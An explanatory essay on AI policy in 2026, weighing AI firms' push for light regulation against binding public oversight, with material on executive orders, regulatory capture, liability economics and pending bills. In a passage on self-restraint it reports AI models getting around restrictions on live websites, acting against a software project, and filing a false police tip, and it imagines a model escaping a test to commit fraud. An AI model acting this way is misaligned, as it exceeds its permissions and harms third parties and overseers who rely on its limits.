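# AI companies' interest in lighter regulation and the case for government control of high-stakes technologies

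## What is in dispute, and what government control can mean

A high-stakes technology is one whose failure, misuse or seizure could cause harm on a national or larger scale, or shift power between states. Nuclear energy is the standard example. Many officials and researchers now put frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, in the same class. In the United States, private companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models. The companies know more about their models than any official does, and they have a financial stake in how much say the government gets.

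One question in dispute is whether a company's interest in lighter rules counts against its argument for them, and so in favor of public control. The other is when a country should not leave a technology to private developers, whatever their motives.

Whether AI companies have an interest in lighter regulation is a separate question from whether government should control high-stakes technologies, though people often confuse the two. A developer that wants to release a model early may still be right that a licensing office would be slow and badly informed. Even with excellent motives, a developer may be the wrong party to decide alone whether the public gets a model that can find security holes in banking software. Self-interest also doesn't always favor fewer rules, since a large company can profit from strict rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

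There are three broad positions. Supporters of light regulation want rules that add little to general law and voluntary commitments, and that give no official the power to stop a release. Supporters of binding oversight would let private firms build and own the technology, but would impose legal duties on them and let officials order changes or block a release. Others want the state to own the technology, by acquiring companies or running its own project.

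Anthropic gave all three camps something to argue about in April 2026, when it announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and gave it only to selected companies and organizations responsible for critical software. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, argues that a lab that holds back a model on such grounds "has already conceded the central premise behind state control". That goes too far, because Anthropic conceded only that some models are too dangerous for an ordinary launch, not that the government should pick which ones. The two sides disagree over who should hold release authority, the power to decide whether and to whom a developer makes a model available.

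### Regulation, control and ownership

Regulation means making and enforcing rules for what firms do. Public control here means any arrangement in which the state, not the developer, makes the final decision on some matter involving a technology, even one as small as whether to file a report. Ownership is a claim on a company's assets and profits, usually with voting rights. Owning part of a company may give a government almost no control over what it does, and a government can block a company's product without holding any of its shares.

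The table runs from the weakest form of government involvement to the strongest.

| Step | Who has the last word | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The state on what developers must report; the developer on release | California's law on frontier models, SB 53 |
| Outside testing | The developer, unless the law ties release to the result | Commerce Department tests of Google, Microsoft and xAI models |
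| Licensing, or power to block a release | An official, subject to the courts | The Federal Aviation Administration's certificate for a new type of airliner |
| Priority access | The state on who gets the product first; the developer on general release | Military orders that factories must fill before civilian ones |
| Shares | The company's board, which answers to all shareholders | The federal government's stake in the chipmaker Intel |
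| Takeover | The state, as owner | Britain's nationalization of its coal mines in 1947 |
| State-run project | The state, from the first design onward | The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs |

The ranking is rough. For example, the government took about a tenth of Intel in 2025, but it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. That stake gives it less power over a dangerous product than an aviation inspector has. President Trump has since shown interest in public stakes in AI companies too.

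A government can also test AI models without controlling their release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their new models before public release, as the *Washington Examiner* reported in *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had such arrangements. The companies joined voluntarily, and no law makes a release depend on the result. The government therefore gains knowledge and probably some influence, but it can't block a release because of a bad test.

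Licensing and a power to block are similar, but they differ in what happens when officials do nothing. Licensing keeps a product off the market until officials approve it, while a power to block lets it go on sale unless they object in time. An understaffed agency therefore delays products under licensing but lets them through if it only has a power to block.

Priority access may mean seeing a product early or being served before other customers. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defense orders ahead of a manufacturer's other business. According to The Cairo Review, President Biden used the same act in a 2023 executive order that required developers of powerful models to give the government their safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The government also gets access through ordinary purchases. According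 to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security, eight leading AI companies agreed in May 2026 to deploy their technology on the military's classified networks. Buying a product gives the government a customer's leverage but no formal say over sales to anyone else. Still, the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic over permitted military uses showed how hard a large customer can push.

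A takeover and a state-run project both put the state in charge. In a takeover, the state acquires a working company, with its staff, customers and debts. A state-run project starts without those, and private firms may still do much of the work. For example, DuPont built and ran the Manhattan Project's plutonium reactors, while the Army decided what they were for.

Strictly, nationalization means that the state takes ownership of a private firm or its assets. Soft nationalization means that the state gains an effective say over private firms through contracts, reviews, security rules or shares, without taking them over. The Cairo Review predicts that Washington will move in stages, from reporting and evaluation to conditions on deployment, and then to classified development and priority claims on hardware. It considers formal nationalization a distant prospect but says the soft kind "is already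 underway". The term becomes too broad if it covers any government review, because it would then apply to decades of ordinary aviation regulation of Boeing. It is most useful for cases where a company is formally free to refuse the government but does not feel able to.

### The June 2026 order, on paper and in practice

That gap opened in the summer of 2026. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The 30-day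 limit covers only the time before partners get the model, so the government could have access more than 30 days before the public does.

All of this is voluntary for the developer. Section 3(c) bars anyone from reading the section as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A draft had allowed the government 90 days, and the legal site Lawfare attributes the disclaimer to a fear that voluntary review would become licensing in practice. OpenAI said within days that it would take part.

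On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable 5, the version of the model that Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on use by foreigners, but the general public lost access too. Officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The restriction proved temporary.

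Two weeks later OpenAI held back its own new model, GPT-5.6, opening it on June 26 only to a small group of partners. The company said publicly that the government had requested the limit, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Adam Conner describes these events in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and concludes that the program is voluntary "in name only".

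Conner writes for a progressive think tank that opposes the administration on much else, but his case rests mainly on OpenAI's own announcement. The company wanted an open launch, officials asked for a limited one, and the company complied. Any claim about what would have happened if OpenAI had refused is an inference from how Anthropic was treated. The inference is fair, and OpenAI's lawyers almost certainly considered it, but it doesn't show that the government had a veto. The Cairo Review offers some support, reporting that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access and continuous consultation before any major launch.

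The legal basis is weak. According to the law site Just Security, a compulsory permit scheme would need authority from an existing statute or a new one, and courts would quickly block a scheme that had neither. Export-control law gave the Commerce Department a way to restrict particular models without a permit scheme, but Congress wrote that law to keep goods and know-how from foreign buyers, not to decide when Americans may use a product.

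Nobody outside a small circle knows exactly who now has the final say, because the terms are secret. Officials completed the voluntary framework in August, but the White House had not released it a month later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Axios did establish one limit in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026): the framework does not restrict open models, which anyone can download, once a developer has released them. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups urged Trump to publish the framework.

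On September 29, Trump and six AI companies added another voluntary measure, an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Trump also made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, so recent federal documents may use "SI" where older ones use "AI".

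### Regulatory capture

Companies will try to influence officials who can delay a product worth billions. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the best-known account of the idea, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because the state can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors or holding up prices. A few firms with a great deal at stake can organize more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little.

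Opponents of public control can argue that if officials get more power, the biggest companies may end up directing how it is used, which is known as regulatory capture. But Stigler's reasoning gives as much reason to distrust a company that asks for rules as one that resists them. Nor does the risk of capture show that having no rules is better, since an industry strong enough to capture a regulator is usually strong enough to prevent one from being created.

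### The law in December 2026

Congress has passed no statute on frontier models, so the binding American rules written specifically for them come from the states. Whether those rules survive depends on preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. Congress can preempt state laws by saying so in a statute, or by passing a law that a state law contradicts. A president can't do it by executive order without a statute to rely on. One draft bill in the House would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

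Thirty-eight states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*. After a proposed moratorium on such laws failed in Congress, as Arroyo (2025) noted in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), directs the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. It also calls for a draft preemption bill that would spare state laws on child safety, among other subjects, but the order itself cancels no state law.

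California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

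European officials have more power over American models than state officials do. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model, tell the provider to restrict it on the EU market or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Party control changes in the new Congress, where federal legislation on frontier models will have to start again.

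## Private development under light rules

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, so American companies still develop them under fairly light rules, even after the government's interventions in the summer of 2026. Supporters of light regulation want to keep most of that freedom because they expect competition and general law to give the public better technology than officials would.

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, made much of this case in a June 2026 essay against nationalizing AI. Its best-known defender in Washington is David Sacks, a technology investor who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and still advises President Trump. Dean Ball, a policy writer who helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, is a less typical supporter because he thinks frontier developers need some oversight, though he wants private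 organizations to provide most of it.

The industry also has a super PAC, Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz*, reported that the group would oppose policies that "stifle innovation", help China overtake the United States or delay AI's benefits. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the group described its main goal as electing candidates from both parties who support a federal AI policy instead of separate state ones. A federal policy could be strict, but OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had earlier supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws when there was no federal law to replace them, which would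 have left developers with very few rules specific to AI.

### Learning by trial and error

Thierer's main argument, made famous by the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that nobody knows in advance which designs, prices and uses of a new technology will work, because much of that knowledge doesn't exist until someone tries. Competing firms try many things at once, customers choose among them, and unsuccessful firms close. An official who has to approve a product beforehand must decide without that knowledge, and will tend to favor the kinds of products and companies the agency already knows. Thierer points out that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms. He doubts that such newcomers would do as well under licensing and compliance reviews.

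Rule-writers have the same trouble predicting what will matter. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that several laws and bills defined the models they covered by technical thresholds. Developers then began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Many of the thresholds would have missed these models, even though they were plainly among the most capable available. Ball concludes that a law should cover the companies at the frontier, with all their models and internal practices, because companies change more slowly than models do. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, he said his main worry was getting locked into a bad arrangement.

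Trial and error is a good way to learn when the errors are small and the people they hurt can switch to another company. A customer who dislikes a chatbot can cancel the subscription, but a hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack may never have bought anything from the company that made the model. Ball accepts this point and writes that even a free society has a legitimate interest in limiting catastrophic misuse of new capabilities. So the argument from discovery is strong for most AI products but much weaker for the few models that could do harm on a national scale.

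### Lawsuits and reputation

Supporters of light regulation think existing law already restrains AI companies. Fraud and hacking are crimes whatever tools the criminal uses, and a company that sells a harmful product risks being sued. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to spend money preventing it, and no official has to work out the right precautions in advance.

Sacks used this argument in September 2026, when the heads of the leading AI companies were calling for a coordinated slowdown. According to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he told the two companies to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reported that he also thought the fears behind such requests were "becoming a panic".

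Reputation gives companies another reason to be careful. Ball expects AI developers to depend heavily on their reputations when they sell large-scale automation to other businesses, especially in regulated industries. A bank that answers to regulators is unlikely to give work to a supplier with a record of security failures.

Constantin notes that Europe has adopted the liability half of Sacks's idea. From December 9, 2026, EU law treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, which means an injured person doesn't have to prove the maker was careless. But Europe applies this law alongside the AI Act, so Europe's experience can't show whether liability alone would be enough.

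Ball doesn't think punishing misuse afterwards is enough. He imagines criminals using AI agents to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have to pursue each case, while the developer might have little obligation to prevent the next 10,000. He thinks any sound system has to make developers bear at least some of the cost of the harm their models make possible.

### Capture and the Civil Aeronautics Board

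Many supporters of light regulation draw on Stigler's theory of capture and expect that a powerful AI agency would end up serving the largest AI companies. Ball explains how this can happen without corruption. Developers understand their models better than officials do, the two sides meet constantly, and officials find it hard not to defer to the developers' expertise.

Ball is just as worried about other lobbies. AI threatens the income of doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, and a single agency with power over AI would give them all one place to lobby. They might, for example, ask it to require licensed professionals to review any AI output that competes with their work. Ball wants elected legislators to settle such conflicts openly instead of leaving them to a supposedly technical agency.

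Thierer's historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. Alfred Kahn, an economist who studied regulated industries, wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry gradually comes to equate the public's interest with that of the existing companies. The board's record supports him. It admitted no new major airline in four decades and turned down all 79 applications to enter the industry between 1950 and 1974. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the board's authority, and they charged roughly half as much for comparable trips.

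President Carter made Kahn the board's chairman in 1977. According to Thierer, Kahn decided that abolishing the board was the only effective way to help consumers. Congress voted in 1978 to phase out controls on routes and fares, and the board closed at the end of 1984. Most large airlines had opposed the change, which is good evidence that the old rules were protecting them.

Inflation-adjusted fares fell a long way over the following decades. They had already been falling before 1978 as jets replaced propeller planes, so deregulation explains only part of the decline. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated that fares in the 1990s were about 22% lower than they would have been under continued regulation. Many new airlines also started up after 1978, including the low-cost carrier People Express, but most failed or merged with others, and four companies now carry most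 domestic passengers.

Congress kept safety regulation, though. The Federal Aviation Administration continued to certify aircraft and inspect airlines, and flying became both safer and cheaper. The board's history is therefore a strong argument against letting officials choose competitors and set prices, but not against government safety checks on dangerous products. An expensive safety test for AI models could still protect incumbents, which is a reason to keep the test cheap and limit it to the most capable models.

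### The race with China

In June 2026 Sacks warned that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead over China in AI, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). If the lead is that short, a rule that delays American companies by six months could erase it without slowing Chinese companies. In September Trump said, "Whoever wins AI wins" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). Thierer adds that private investment and open competition put the United States ahead, so it would give up its main advantage by copying a more centralized system.

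How much a rule slows AI developers depends on what it delays. A developer can still train its next model during a 30-day review before release. Customers might get every American model a month later, but the delay wouldn't grow from one model to the next.

Ball has given a reason to think it might. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), he argued that a frontier model makes most of its money in its first few months on sale, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay in that period loses income that could have helped pay for the next model. He also wrote that nobody builds $100 billion data centers to serve only the hundred or so companies the government might approve. The China argument is therefore a strong objection to a slow licensing office or long limits on who may buy a model, but only a weak one to a short test with a fixed deadline.

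Trump and Sacks use this argument to keep government out, but people who want more state control start from the same premise. If AI will decide which country is more powerful, the government has an obvious interest in who gets the models and how well companies protect them. If China stole the best American model, the theft could erase a nine-month lead much faster than any review could.

### Speech

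People increasingly ask AI models about politics, history and the news. Thierer fears that a government with power over AI companies would use it to influence the answers. It could do so without ordering censorship, because if an official can delay a product worth billions, the company has good reason to avoid output that displeases the official's boss.

Thierer's best evidence comes from broadcasting, where stations need a federal license and must serve "the public interest", a standard that officials can interpret broadly. He writes that Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war and over late-night hosts' jokes about Trump. Sacks makes a similar argument about government ownership. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that Sacks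 warned a "central government AI" could rewrite history, spy on Americans and make benefits depend on approved behavior. In his view, beating China would be no victory if the United States ended up with a Chinese-style social credit system.

These are serious objections to state ownership and to any licensing power with vague criteria. They are much weaker against a published test of whether a model can break into computer networks, since the result doesn't depend on the model's politics. The federal framework of 2026 does badly by this standard because it is secret.

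Private control has its own risks for speech, because a few companies already decide what the most popular models will and won't output. Thierer's answer is many competing models, so that a person who distrusts one can use another. That works as long as several good ones are available.

### How far the companies' interest is the public's

Together, these arguments suggest that a company's self-interest can also serve the public. A developer makes money by selling products that people find useful and trust enough to keep using. Competition passes much of the benefit on to customers, and the industry's growth helps the country stay ahead of China. On this view, an AI company that objects to a six-month licensing process is protecting both its profits and the interests of everyone who would have used the product during those six months.

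Altman said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and for people having agency, according to Austin (2026) in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*. Austin replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, and cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57% of Americans favored immediate federal regulation and 63% favored a pause in AI development and data center construction until safeguards were in place. Those results make it hard to claim that the companies simply want what the public wants, though the public may be wrong about what would be good for it.

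The two interests overlap most in everyday quality, because an unreliable product loses customers, and least in rare disasters, where the company keeps the profit from an early launch and strangers may suffer most of the damage. Some companies now say they shouldn't settle such matters alone. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI asked Congress in September 2026 for mandatory rules that included evaluations before release. Sacks and Thierer are therefore defending more freedom than at least one of the largest developers says it wants.

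### Ball's private certifiers

Ball's 2025 proposal is meant to provide expert oversight without a central regulator. A legislature would set up a commission to license several private organizations, which would write safety standards and inspect AI developers. Each developer could choose one of these organizations or stay out. A developer that joined would undergo a yearly audit and receive a certificate if it met the standards.

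In return, the certified developer would get protection from tort suits, which are civil claims over wrongful injury or loss, when someone else causes harm by misusing its model. Ball compares AI developers to telephone companies, which don't have to compensate every victim of phone fraud. He thinks AI has so many uses that its makers would otherwise face claims over nearly anything, and that judges and juries without technical knowledge would end up setting safety standards case by case.

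The protection wouldn't cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it wouldn't affect consumer protection or civil rights law. A company would also remain liable for what its models did while under its own control, for instance if one escaped from an internal test and began to defraud people. Ball suggests that lawmakers could narrow the protection further by limiting it to incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage.

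Developers could all choose the most lenient certifier. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's license, which would strip all of its clients of legal protection. A careful company would then have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. But this penalty might be too drastic to use. If the certifier's clients included two or three of the largest AI companies, a commission would hesitate to expose all of them to lawsuits because of one client's failure.

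Certifiers would also have a financial conflict of interest. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would usually select and pay the organizations that certify them, so a strict certifier could lose business. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. The institute would instead require AI companies to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. Ball recognizes part of the problem and suggests limiting how many of a certifier's staff may come from the industry, but developers would still pay the certifier.

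Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the paper, turned his idea into model legislation. Fathom cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority as a precedent in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*. That private body regulates thousands of American brokerage firms, but a federal agency supervises it, and firms that sell securities to the public generally have to belong to it. Under Ball's proposal, participation would be voluntary for AI developers.

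California has adopted a version of the plan without its main incentive. The original bill, SB 813, offered immunity from civil suits over harm from certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). The bill no longer offered immunity when Governor Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) provides for state-approved auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one. A court may consider an audit in a suit over harm from an AI system, but the audit doesn't decide the case. Companies may still volunteer for audits to reassure customers, but they have much less to gain than under Ball's plan.

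The federal interventions of 2026 made Ball more critical of government control but didn't turn him against oversight. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) records his complaint that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval for a model. According to SmarterX, his remedy was to have government-certified auditors check each AI company against its own published safety framework. Ball has since joined OpenAI, where he leads a policy team. OpenAI would benefit from the legal protection he proposed, but the job can't explain his 2025 paper, which came out more than a year earlier.

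### Have the companies restrained themselves?

Light regulation depends on companies holding back dangerous products when no official can make them do so. The best evidence that they will is Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, which no law required and which cost the company sales to the general public. Anthropic later released a public version, Fable, with safeguards that users generally found far too strict, according to *Leviathan Waking* (Ball, 2026). The limited release also helped Anthropic somewhat by advertising how powerful the model was, but few companies deliberately make their new flagship product hard to buy.

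Ball gives a less flattering account of the days before the June export controls. When officials demanded that Anthropic withdraw Fable over the flaw in its safeguards, the company didn't, for reasons Ball calls unclear. It may well have been right that the problem was minor. But it refused to act on the government's concern, although it had held back over a danger it saw itself. Self-restraint normally works this way, which leaves the public relying on the company's judgment.

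Companies have also weakened their written promises. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, to say it might relax its own safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protection. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures weren't ready. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the less careful ones will set the pace. A single company can reasonably believe this, but if every company reasons this way, each one's safeguards depend on what its least careful serious rival does.

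The companies' leaders seem to agree they have this problem. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind said they supported a coordinated slowdown, as Romoser and colleagues reported. Sacks answered that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He also accused companies that wanted an antitrust exemption of trying to form a cartel. He's right that nobody is forcing the companies to build it, and that competitors can abuse permission to coordinate. But each company still fears that if it stops first, it will only lose its place to a rival.

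In October 2026 two reports described AI models acting on real computer systems in ways that nobody intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* said its Claude models had done so on outside websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had found a way around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, described a test in which an Anthropic model had acted against a real software project. The institute said no harm resulted. Its test had left the model connected to the internet with some safeguards off, so the incident is better evidence about the model than about Anthropic's caution. Anthropic's report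 is better evidence about the company's self-restraint, because the company was in charge of the systems involved.

Defenders of light regulation can reply that Anthropic investigated its own models, published embarrassing findings and accepted a burdensome precaution without an order from a regulator. A company that expected punishment for every incident might search less hard for incidents. This is a fair point, and Anthropic deserves credit for the report.

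In one case, however, Anthropic took about two months to detect and report what a model had done on a police website, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points to two other incidents from May and June 2026 that became known only later, and warns that others may go unreported. Companies voluntarily disclose some of their failures, but outsiders have no way to count the rest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving independent auditors secure access to companies' private information so they can check whether a developer's account is accurate.

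## Private development under binding public oversight

Supporters of binding oversight would let a company build and sell a frontier model, but not be the final judge of its safety. They want a safety standard set by law, someone outside the company to check the model against it, and an official with the power to act if the model fails.

Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, expressed this view by saying, "No industry gets to police itself." On September 16, 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups argued for it in a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups asked for safety standards that the government writes and can enforce, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to set stricter rules than Congress. The signers included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, as well as the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

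That is roughly true of American industry, but it doesn't explain why lawsuits and reputation aren't enough for AI. The best explanation comes from economic work done about forty years ago.

### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared letting people sue after an accident with setting safety rules beforehand as ways to control dangerous activities. He thought the better choice depended on four things.

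One factor in choosing between lawsuits and regulation is who knows more about the danger. A company that understands its risks better than officials do will usually choose better precautions, as long as it expects to pay for accidents. AI developers know their models better than anyone in government, so this factor seems to favor lawsuits. But officials know some things that developers don't, such as which groups are trying to make a biological weapon.

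Shavell also asked whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause, and whether anyone would sue it. Victims may not know who hurt them, or each may lose too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Both problems apply to AI. A frontier model could contribute to a disaster that causes more damage than its developer is worth, and investigators who trace a cyberattack to a criminal gang may never learn which model the gang used.

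His last test is the cost of running the system. Courts spend money only after someone suffers harm, while inspectors have to visit careful companies as well as careless ones. The expense of inspection is a good reason not to regulate an activity with thousands of small participants, but so few companies build frontier models that inspecting all of them would cost very little compared with the possible damage.

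Shavell concluded that many dangerous activities need both lawsuits and rules. He also argued that obeying the rules shouldn't excuse a company from paying for harm, because companies would have no reason to do more than the rules require. Ball's plan to protect certified developers from some lawsuits has this problem.

### The company that cannot pay

Shavell's later paper *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains why a company takes too little care when it is judgment proof, meaning it doesn't own enough to pay what a court orders. The company can't lose more than everything it has, so any harm beyond that amount costs it nothing extra.

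Suppose a company is worth $852 billion, the value investors put on OpenAI in early 2026. To use made-up risks, say its next model has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm, and a $20 billion precaution would remove that risk entirely. The expected harm is $50 billion, so society would come out $30 billion ahead if the company took the precaution. But the company can lose at most $852 billion, so its own expected loss is only about $8.5 billion. If it cared only about money, it would not spend $20 billion to avoid that loss.

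With these numbers, a company would have to be worth $2 trillion before the precaution paid for itself. Alphabet, Google's parent company, passed that value in 2024. The threat of a lawsuit might therefore restrain Google but not a smaller rival with an equally dangerous model.

The legal rule also affects whether a company takes precautions. Suppose a cheaper precaution, costing $4 billion, would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.8%, saving society $10 billion in expected harm. Under strict liability, where the company pays for any harm it causes, the precaution would save the company about $1.7 billion, so the company would decline it. Under negligence, the more common rule in American accident law, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing. Spending the $4 billion might then free the company from the whole $8.5 billion in expected liability, so it would take the precaution. But this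 works only if a court can determine what reasonable care was, and for a new kind of model there may be no settled practice to compare the company's conduct with.

Insurance doesn't solve the problem on its own. A company has little reason to buy coverage for losses it would never have to pay. Congress could require insurance, but no private insurer could pay a $5 trillion claim. Insurers' reluctance to cover a large nuclear accident was one reason Congress capped nuclear operators' liability in 1957.

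Executives may refuse to risk a disaster even when taking the risk would be profitable. An official wouldn't know the true probability of a disaster any better than the company does. The calculation is a strong argument for having some rule, but it doesn't determine what the rule should be.

### The proposals in Congress

Members of Congress proposed several rules in 2026, but Congress had passed none by early December. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reported.

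On the same day, Jacobs, Celeste Maloy of Utah and Don Beyer of Virginia released an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating their own bill. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that they might introduce it within a week. They were still negotiating in October. Anthropic wrote the remaining proposal, a confidential draft that Politico published on October 16.

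| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a model, and when | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Private evaluators that the Commerce Department licenses and the developer hires | The commerce secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports concerning catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Licensed evaluators with guaranteed access inside the company | No change reported | Sets a federal floor |
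| SAFE AI Act outline, November | Outside reviewers | The government, when a model poses a serious and immediate danger | Sets a floor; states may go further |
| Senate draft, September | Still in dispute | The government, for certain models it judges unsafe; the company may go to court | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic draft, October | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | A federal judge, if the department proves an imminent risk | Overrides state rules on the same subjects as the July bill, and stops states from suspending models |

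None of these would require a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The company would still decide when to launch, and officials would have to step in to stop a release.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but it places more duties on larger companies. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator. A new under secretary of commerce could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If a company learned to build a dangerous model cheaply, it could escape the strictest rules until Congress acted again.

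The evaluator would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. It would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough for the benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks. Its assessment would cover models the company used only internally, which is important because several of the incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

Developers would still choose and pay their evaluators, so the objection to Ball's private certifiers applies here too. The bill's main protection against this is the license. The under secretary could set conflict-of-interest rules, order extra assessments and revoke the license of an evaluator that approved inadequate safeguards. But licensed evaluators would be immune from almost any lawsuit over a disaster they failed to prevent. Developers would get no such immunity, which is consistent with Shavell's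 position.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies sort models into hazard levels, much as the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities, and place independent examiners inside the companies. Its examples include the Pentagon staff who work in contractors' factories and watch weapons being built. In the Senate talks, Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to test their models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

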